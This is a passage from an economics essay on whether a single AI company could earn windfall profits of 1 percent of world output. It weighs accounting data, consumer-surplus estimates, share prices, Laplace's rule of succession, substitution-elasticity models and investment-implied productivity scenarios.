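Both signals can mislead. Most firms use AI through the cloud, and national accounts record their payments as ordinary purchases, like electricity, rather than as the use of capital. If a firm pays $100 million in wages, earns $2 million from AI systems it owns and spends $8 million on AI from the cloud, the statistics put its AI income at 2 percent of wages, but the figure is 10 percent with the cloud services included. The other $8 million is recorded at the AI providers, so the statistics overstate how much AI benefits its makers and understate how much it benefits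 its users. No official price index adjusts properly for improvements in AI either, so its rental price has fallen more than recorded.

Bontadini and colleagues build a trial price index that adjusts for quality. Taken alone, the index suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Their estimates of how firms substitute between inputs give less reason to expect this. Many firms have not yet reorganised their work around AI, and making one step of a job very cheap adds little if a slower step still delays the rest.

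They also estimate that AI chips brought in about $180 billion in 2025, while applications, models, developer tools and AI cloud services together brought in about $72 billion. Their base-case projection for 2035 is roughly $1.1 trillion for chips and $1.9 trillion for the other four. If world output grows by about 5 percent a year after 2031, the windfall threshold in 2035 will also be about $1.9 trillion. To earn a windfall from those four, one company would need to own every application, model, tool and AI cloud service and have no costs. They describe the projection as illustrative and highly uncertain, and it is not a forecast of a world with AGI.

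Axios' *Why U.S. corporate profits are surging* reports that American companies' domestic profits rose to 12.2 percent of US gross domestic income in early 2026, the highest share since the early 1950s. The rise is consistent with income shifting from workers to owners, but much of the increase comes from building data centres and making the equipment for them, and would fade if the building stopped.

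### What users gain beyond what they pay

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect users to keep most of the value of AI, though they give no estimate. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it in 2025 by asking Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI tools for a month. The average was about $98, which across roughly 82 million users comes to $97 billion for 2024, about 24 times the combined worldwide revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic that year.

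The estimate depends on what people say a tool is worth to them, and a few heavy users can raise the average a lot. It also measures the value of having any AI tool at all. Someone who would want $98 to give up all AI tools might want only a few dollars to switch from ChatGPT to a rival, and that smaller amount limits what a lab can charge. This is the main reason large gains for users don't lead to large profits for one lab.

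Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. About 100 million people pay, or 8.5 percent of weekly users, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI now also earns some money from showing advertisements.

Gains to businesses are harder to estimate. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that companies' use of AI agents is still below 10 percent in almost every business function. Most companies have therefore had little to gain so far, and no one knows how they would divide a much larger gain with their suppliers.

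### What investors are paying for

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each. At that price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

That price sets a rough limit on how likely investors think a windfall is. A company whose profits just reached the windfall threshold would keep about $1 trillion a year after tax, and at twenty times yearly profit it would be worth $20 trillion. If that happened in ten years and investors wanted a 10 percent annual return, the $20 trillion would be worth $7.7 trillion today. A price of $1.5 trillion implies a chance of at most 19 percent, and less if the shares would be worth anything without a windfall. By early December the price had risen to 45 percent above the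 offer, which raises the limit to about 28 percent.

The true figure must be lower, because investors also expect Anthropic to be worth something if it becomes a very large company without earning a windfall. A different date or price multiple would change the result a great deal. Still, the price is compatible with a windfall being possible but hard to reconcile with one being likely.

### Readings that would count for each view

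Most of the evidence so far favours the view that the gains from AI will go to rivals, suppliers and customers. Suppliers are earning the profits, AI companies' leads have been short, and most users pay nothing. But revenue has grown about as fast as the first view requires, prices for the best models have not collapsed, and customers have been willing to pay twenty times more for a better model.

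None of this can settle the question, because today's systems are not AGI. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue equals about 0.2 percent of the world's labour income. They mostly sell tools that help people with their jobs, and a company will switch to a cheaper tool if it is nearly as good. If only one system could do the whole job without supervision, its maker would compete with the worker's wage instead of a rival's price. Today's market offers little evidence about how long that situation would last.

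| Measure | Late 2026 | Reading that would favour a windfall | Reading that would favour rivals, suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lab's run rate | 0.06 percent of GWP | Several more years of growth at the present rate | Growth slows while rivals catch up |
| Operating margin after research costs | Near zero at Anthropic | Above 40 percent while the lab keeps its lead | Near zero at much higher sales |
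| Price of an unchanged leading model | Modest cuts and discounts | The lab raises it and keeps its customers | It falls towards the running cost |
| Delay before open-weight models catch up | Three to eight months | Longer, especially on long tasks | Shorter, especially on long tasks |
| Margins by type of company | Chips 41 percent, models −59 percent | Labs overtake their suppliers | Suppliers stay ahead, or customers' own profits rise |

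Supporting the view that governments would step in requires different evidence, such as a sales tax, price cap or licensing order that reduced a lab's profit before tax.

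## Why the lack of a precedent makes AGI economics hard to reason about

It could take years for AI labs' prices, margins and leads over competitors to show whether one company can earn 1 percent of gross world product. Until then, estimates have to rely on the historical record, economic models built to match it, and investors' decisions. These can predict an oil company's profit next year fairly well, but they are much less reliable for a profit no company has ever earned, especially if it depends on AGI, which nobody has built.

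### What a record of zero is worth

The obvious way to turn a record into a probability is to divide the number of successes by the number of tries. For windfall profits that gives zero, but it would also have given zero for powered flight in 1902. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a formula that avoids this problem, which statisticians call the rule of succession:

chance that the next try succeeds = (successes so far + 1) ÷ (tries so far + 2)

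Laplace assumed that every try has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first try all values from 0 to 100 percent are equally likely. His formula estimates the chance that the next try succeeds by adding one success and one failure to the record and taking the share of successes. After n tries without a success, the estimate is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

To use it, we have to decide what counts as a try.

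| What counts as a try | Tries without a windfall | Chance for the next try |
|---|---|---|
| A year since 1602, when the Dutch East India Company began | 424 | 0.2% |
| A year since 1900 | 126 | 0.8% |
| A full year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 | 3 | 20% |
| A general-purpose technology | 3 | 20% |
| One year of one large company, with 4,000 companies a year since 1900 | 504,000 | 0.0002% |

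The rows don't all measure the same thing, but they all cover the same history, and someone who wants a high or a low number can find one.

The yearly counts fail because Laplace's rule gives every year the same chance. No company in 1930 had a product that could do most people's jobs. If AGI arrives, the chance in the following years could be much higher than in any year on record, and if it doesn't, the chance may be close to zero. Starting the count in 2023 leaves out the irrelevant years, but then the two imaginary tries that the rule adds affect the estimate almost as much as the three real ones.

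The last row gives the chance that one particular company earns a windfall next year, so it isn't strong evidence against a windfall in general. The rule still gives a 0.8 percent chance that any of the 4,000 companies earns one, so counting companies adds half a million tries but no information.

General-purpose technologies are more like AI. The three in the table, the computer, electricity and the internal combustion engine, are examples from O'Keefe and colleagues. Longer lists include bronze, money and the printing press, and using a list of 25 would lower the estimated chance of a windfall from 20 percent to 3.7 percent. The electricity industry also had many local suppliers, so the lack of a windfall there is weak evidence about a technology that one company could sell everywhere.

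Even if everyone agreed on a starting date, the answer would depend on how finely we divide the time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One seismologist treats the decade as a single try and gets a 67 percent chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Her assistant treats it as ten yearly tries and gets 52 percent. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit of time. If T years have passed without a success, then

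chance of at least one success in the next t years = t ÷ (T + t)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a windfall from the number of years that have passed without one. It gives a 7 percent chance of a windfall within ten years if we start counting in 1900, and 71 percent if we start with the release of ChatGPT. The starting date is still a matter of choice.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives 50 percent before the first try. The rule would have given a 50 percent chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons. The essay suggests choosing a sensible first-try chance from similar cases and using 1 ÷ (n + M + 2), where n is the number of failures so far and a larger M means a lower starting chance. If we assume that each general-purpose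 technology had a 2 percent chance of producing a windfall, M is 48. After three such technologies without a windfall, the formula gives 1 ÷ 53, or 1.9 percent, which is almost the same as the 2 percent we assumed.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used a more careful version of this method to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that decades of research had not produced it. His central estimate was 4 percent when he measured tries in calendar years, 8 percent when he used growth in researchers' total working time, and 15 percent when he used growth in computing power. The last two were higher because he expected research time and computing power to grow quickly, so the coming years would contain more tries. His numbers are five years old and concern AGI rather than profits, but estimating the chance of a windfall involves the same choice of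 how to measure tries. Spending on AI has grown so fast that, if we measured tries in dollars, a large part of them would fall in the last three years.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, estimated the chance of another unprecedented event, human extinction caused by AGI, by comparing it with many kinds of past events. His estimates of the chance by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons he used and how he combined them. Critics call this method "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing the comparison it likes. Freitas-Groff answers that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a high or low estimate relies on.

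I think that is a fair defence, but it doesn't help much with windfalls. The best comparison would be with companies that owned a cheap substitute for most human work, and there have been none. With no past cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 50 percent, which only reflects that we don't know.

### How easily AI could replace people

Economists can model a windfall without a past example, but they build their models to match a past in which workers received most of the income. According to Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), labour's share of income in American business outside farming was fairly constant for decades after the Second World War. It fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022, and had not fallen further by early 2026.

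In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira published a model in which automation raises both growth and the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that both were roughly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, and look for a model that could produce steady shares despite automation. That is a reasonable way to explain the past, but a model chosen because it keeps labour's share steady may be the wrong one if AI is different from earlier machines.

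The result depends mostly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers. A standard formula for output is

Y = (a × A^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is output, A is the amount of AI, L is the amount of labour and a is a constant that reflects how important AI is. In a competitive market, each input earns what its last unit adds to output. For AI, this is a × (Y ÷ A)^(1 − r). Multiplying by A and dividing by Y gives AI's share of income, a × (A ÷ Y)^r. Labour's share is (1 − a) × (L ÷ Y)^r, so

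AI's income ÷ labour's income = (a ÷ (1 − a)) × (A ÷ L)^r

Suppose AI earns 10 percent of the income it shares with labour, a ratio of 1 to 9, and the amount of AI then rises a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. The ratio is multiplied by 100^r, where r is (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. If σ is 1.5, r is one third and the ratio rises by a factor of 4.6, to about 0.52. AI's share becomes 0.52 ÷ 1.52, or 34 percent. If σ is 0.5, r is −1, the ratio falls to 1 to 900 and AI's share is about 0.1 percent.

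| Elasticity σ | AI's share of income | Output compared with before | Wages compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 10% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 | 34% | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 53% | 3.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 71% | 5.3 times | 1.7 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor (σ) is 0.5, people and AI need each other, like drivers and cars. Once AI is plentiful, more of it is worth very little without more people. If the supply of AI grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same, the price of AI relative to wages falls to a ten-thousandth of what it was, and the income of AI's owners relative to workers' falls to a hundredth.

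Nobody has good evidence about which row is right. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on developing countries, treats this elasticity of substitution as its key parameter and notes that existing estimates are for traditional capital, not AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. But according to Haver Analytics' article, AI agents are near-perfect substitutes for workers in some occupations, which would push the overall elasticity above 1.

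Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales equal about 0.2 percent of the world's labour income. From that starting point, a hundredfold increase at a σ of 1.5 gives AI a share of only about 0.9 percent.

### Bottlenecks and full automation

A single elasticity hides something important, because AI may replace people completely in one task and depend on them in the next. Aghion and colleagues model output as a combination of many tasks, each of which either machines or people perform. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. In their model,

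machines' income ÷ labour's income = (β ÷ (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here β is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the stock of machines and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1. Automating more tasks raises the machines' share of income, but adding more machines lowers it because the tasks they do become cheap. If σ is 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks instead of 50 percent multiplies the ratio of machines' income to workers' income by 81. An 81-fold increase in machines per worker cancels this out.

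In one example from Aghion and colleagues, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. The machines' share of income levels off at about a third, and people keep two thirds even as the number of tasks they do shrinks towards zero, because those tasks are essential and expensive. Aghion and colleagues say that the outcome depends on detailed assumptions about how automation proceeds, and that economists don't know enough to choose the right ones.

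Jones and Tonetti take a similar model, fit it to American data going back to 1950, and simulate the future. Growth speeds up, but output is only 4 percent higher after twenty years than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19 percent higher after forty. They compare three long-run paths:

- Machines eventually do everything, and the owners of capital receive all income.
- People always keep a few tasks, and labour ends up with all income.
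- Capital's share stays constant.

Output per person is very similar on all three paths for the next 75 years. Someone who watched only economic growth could therefore wait decades without learning whether income was going to workers or to the owners of AI. Jones and Tonetti call the January draft very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry firms had automated. They keep the finding that bottlenecks make the acceleration slow in a later version.

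The bottleneck argument depends on some work always remaining for people. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh drop that assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and let AI take over increasingly complex ones. If there is always enough work beyond AI's reach, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse, and they can fall before then if automation outpaces investment in new capital.

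Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia in which work shifts towards bottlenecks, the tasks that machines do badly. This protects wages for a while, but the people who do those tasks also produce data that developers use to automate them, so wages stagnate in the long run.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) shows why early data may not settle what AI's long-run share of income will be. If human thinking remains essential, AI's share rises at first and then falls towards zero. If AI can broadly replace human thinking, the share of the economy that depends on human work gradually vanishes. AI's share of income could rise over the next few years in either case.

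A large income share for AI would not necessarily give any one company a windfall, because that income also pays for chips, power and data centres and may be split among several companies. Suppose AI and labour together earn half of gross world product (GWP) and AI gets 34 percent of that, or 17 percent of GWP. To earn a windfall of 1 percent of GWP, one company would need half of AI's income and a 12 percent profit margin, which is plausible for a dominant firm. At a σ of 0.5, AI's income would be about 0.06 percent of GWP, so even a company that received all of it and had no costs would earn less than a tenth of a windfall.

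### The threshold moves too

Because the threshold grows with the world economy, a forecast of a company's profit can't show whether it will earn a windfall without a forecast of gross world product (GWP). If GWP grows by 3 percent a year after inflation, the threshold would be about $2.3 trillion in today's prices after twenty years. At 5 percent, a rate that growth eventually reaches in all of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, it would be $3.4 trillion. A company that earned $2.5 trillion would have a windfall in the first case but not in the second.

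Fast growth is also hard to measure when some goods become nearly free. In the earlier example with a σ of 0.5, suppose AI's output and human work are two products that people buy, and the quantity of AI output rises a hundredfold. The economy becomes 10.9 times as large at the old prices but grows by only about 0.1 percent at the new prices, because the extra AI output is then worth almost nothing. Statisticians avoid these extremes by updating prices every year, and if the change happened gradually they would report growth of about 11 percent.

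Farming has already gone through something like this. Aghion and colleagues note that agriculture's share of output has been falling towards zero as its productivity has risen. American farms now account for less than 1 percent of the country's GDP, even though food is still essential. If AI made most goods as cheap relative to incomes as grain is now, GWP would consist mostly of what remained scarce, such as land, personal care and other work that people still wanted humans to do.

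A windfall therefore needs AI that is both useful and expensive. A monopolist might achieve this even if σ were low, by selling less AI at a higher price. The calculations above leave out this possibility because they assume competition sets the price. They also don't show whether the company could keep rivals out for long enough to earn a windfall.

### A company too large to leave the economy unchanged

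A company with $3.2 trillion in sales can't ignore the effect of its price increases on national wages and interest rates the way a bakery can. The estimate that one company could earn a windfall by doing a fifth of the world's paid work assumed that wages and total output would stay fixed, but both would change.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) illustrates the problem with an attempt to quantify the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" predicted by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year, which adds about $52 trillion to annual output. But the United States has only about 170 million workers. In a standard model where a third of income goes to capital and the amount of capital doesn't change, 300 million more would add about $31 trillion,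 and wages would fall by 29 percent. Lower wages would also reduce what an AI company could charge.

Wages could also rise. In the baseline case of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages but lowers labour's share of income, because output grows faster than pay. Wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above about 3. So an AI company might be competing with a rising wage, which would let it charge more.

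The AI company could still have buyers if AI replaced its customers' jobs, because total income doesn't have to fall. If firms save $12.8 trillion in wages and pay $6.4 trillion for AI instead, the other $6.4 trillion goes to their owners or, through lower prices, to their customers. The AI company's revenue goes to its suppliers, employees and shareholders.

Shareholders might spend less of the windfall than workers would have. If workers spend 95 cents of each extra dollar and shareholders spend 50 cents, moving $1.28 trillion a year from workers to shareholders would reduce consumer spending by $576 billion, or 0.45 percent of gross world product. Investment could fill the gap, for example if the company spent its profits on data centres. If investment didn't fill it, central banks could cut interest rates to encourage borrowing, but they might not be able to cut them far enough. The company's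 sales would then fall, along with other companies' sales.

The loss of customers could also spread from one country to another. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if automation first removes jobs in rich countries, those countries may buy less from poorer ones, which would lose jobs too. An estimate that covers only one country would miss this.

AI companies are already large enough to affect the market for capital. Wachter and Wachter put the planned 2026 investment of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $755 billion, about 14 percent of all private fixed investment in the United States, though the comparison is rough because the companies also invest abroad. If they have to offer investors higher returns to raise this much money, each data centre must earn more profit to justify its cost. A company earning only normal returns would need $8.5 trillion of hardware to earn a windfall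 at a required return of 15 percent, but $7.1 trillion at 18 percent. More expensive capital could therefore bring a windfall closer without making AI more useful.

### What investment implies about future productivity

Wachter and Wachter try to work around the lack of a precedent by asking what companies must believe to invest as much as they do. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72.

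Their model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. In the AI sector, the amount of capital that companies want is proportional to productivity, so if productivity doubles, they want twice as much. This lets them work backwards from investment to productivity:

1. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If this only replaced equipment that wears out at 25 percent a year, they had $620 billion of capital.
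2. Actual and projected investment from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion.
3. If companies want x times their old capital, they have to replace the first year's wear, expand, and then replace the wear on the larger stock for three more years.

Adding these up gives

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x)

and x is about 2.7. For the investment to break even, AI-sector productivity must have risen by a factor of 2.7, or 170 percent. They call this a boom, and it has to be something managers believe has already happened.

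They then assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. The table shows the three possible outcomes. The last column is their figure for AI capital multiplied by the 15 percent return they assume investors require.

| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed chance | Extra GDP growth by 2030 | AI sector's share of GDP | AI capital | Yearly return to all owners of AI capital |
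|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5 points | 8% | $1.8 trillion | $0.26 trillion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20 points | 19% | $4.7 trillion | $0.71 trillion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58 points | 39% | $12.8 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

The paper's introduction gives about 40 points for the singularity case, but its abstract, results and conclusion all give 58. All the growth figures hold output in the rest of the economy at its earlier level.

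Only the moderate case comes from investment data. The other two depend on the 50 percent chances, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest uncertainty. Windfall Trust treats the larger scenarios as unlikely extremes and the moderate one as the most useful for decisions, but Wachter and Wachter's assumptions give the larger ones a combined chance of 75 percent.

The last column shows that all AI investors together earn less than the current windfall threshold of $1.28 trillion in the first two scenarios. In the singularity scenario, one company would need to own at least two thirds of all AI capital to reach it. But this isn't evidence that a windfall is unlikely, because Wachter and Wachter assume that companies earn no economic profit, which rules out the pricing power that could make one company exceptionally rich.

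Wachter and Wachter also acknowledge that managers may be wrong. Companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and the current investment may also be a bubble. Even sensible managers can invest too much in total if each expects to win most of the market. Five companies that each build for half of the customers will together have two and a half times the capacity needed. Wachter and Wachter test this possibility by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The productivity increase needed to justify its investment then ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the implied boom is still large. But a company trying to protect a monopoly might build less than it could profitably use, and the true boom would then be larger than its investment implies.

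### What share prices and interest rates add

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use stock market data and a simple formula in which the return investors require equals the dividend yield plus the expected growth of dividends. In May 2026, the S&P 500 index of large American companies had a dividend yield of about 1 percent. Wachter and Wachter assume investors require a return of about 8 percent after inflation, including 5 points for the risk of owning shares. This implies expected dividend growth of 7 percent a year. For AI booms alone to account for this growth, the chance of a boom would have to be about 4 percent each year.

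If investors accepted 3 percentage points of compensation for risk instead of 5, the same share prices would imply a yearly chance of less than 3 percent. High prices could also mean that investors expect large companies to keep more of their customers' money, even without a productivity boom.

Interest rates are another possible signal. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push rates up. But the possibility of a boom also makes the future more uncertain, which leads cautious people to save more. In Wachter and Wachter's extreme case, where AI has become almost the whole economy, the safe interest rate rises by about 2 percentage points if investors are mildly risk-averse and by less than 0.1 points if they are very risk-averse. A small rise in rates could therefore mean that investors expect little from AI, or that they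 expect a lot but are cautious.

Their headline result, that safe rates rise by half a percentage point and the extra return on shares by 3 points, also comes from the extreme scenario. In the moderate scenario, with the same aversion to risk, safe rates rise by about 0.2 points and the extra return on shares by about 0.03. Windfall Trust contrasts these results with a 2026 paper by Chow and colleagues, who find a large effect on interest rates but an unclear effect on the extra return, partly because AI that escapes human control could destroy the value of companies.

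Even if we could read interest rates perfectly, we would learn about growth, not about which company gets the income. A single AI company's share price is more relevant. Anthropic's in early December implied at most about a 28 percent chance that it would earn a windfall in ten years. That calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to investors in every future. But someone who expects to lose their job in a world where Anthropic earns a windfall might buy its shares as insurance and pay more than the odds justify. The limit would fall to 14 percent if investors valued a dollar twice as much in that world, and rise to 56 percent if they expected everyone to be rich and valued a dollar half as much.

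### Conclusions that don't need a precedent

Some reasoning about windfalls still holds because it rests on arithmetic. Whatever happens to growth, wages or interest rates, a company can't earn 1 percent of GWP without collecting at least that much in sales. Even if Anthropic had no costs, its sales would have to become sixteen times as large relative to the world economy to reach that level.

A useful product isn't enough to earn windfall profits, because competition can push its price towards its cost however fast the economy grows. We can't tell from estimates of future growth whether one company will escape that.

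The historical record doesn't support any precise probability that an AI company will earn windfall profits. No company has ever earned them, but that is compatible with a chance of 1 in 1,000 and with 1 in 5, and a person's estimate will mostly reflect the comparison they started from. Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create doesn't support a precise estimate either, since it is an average over innovations that didn't replace people in most of their work.

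A promise like the Windfall Clause has an advantage here because it takes effect only when a company's accounts show a windfall profit. Its signatories and critics can therefore agree on what the company would owe even if their estimates of the odds of a windfall differ by a factor of 200.
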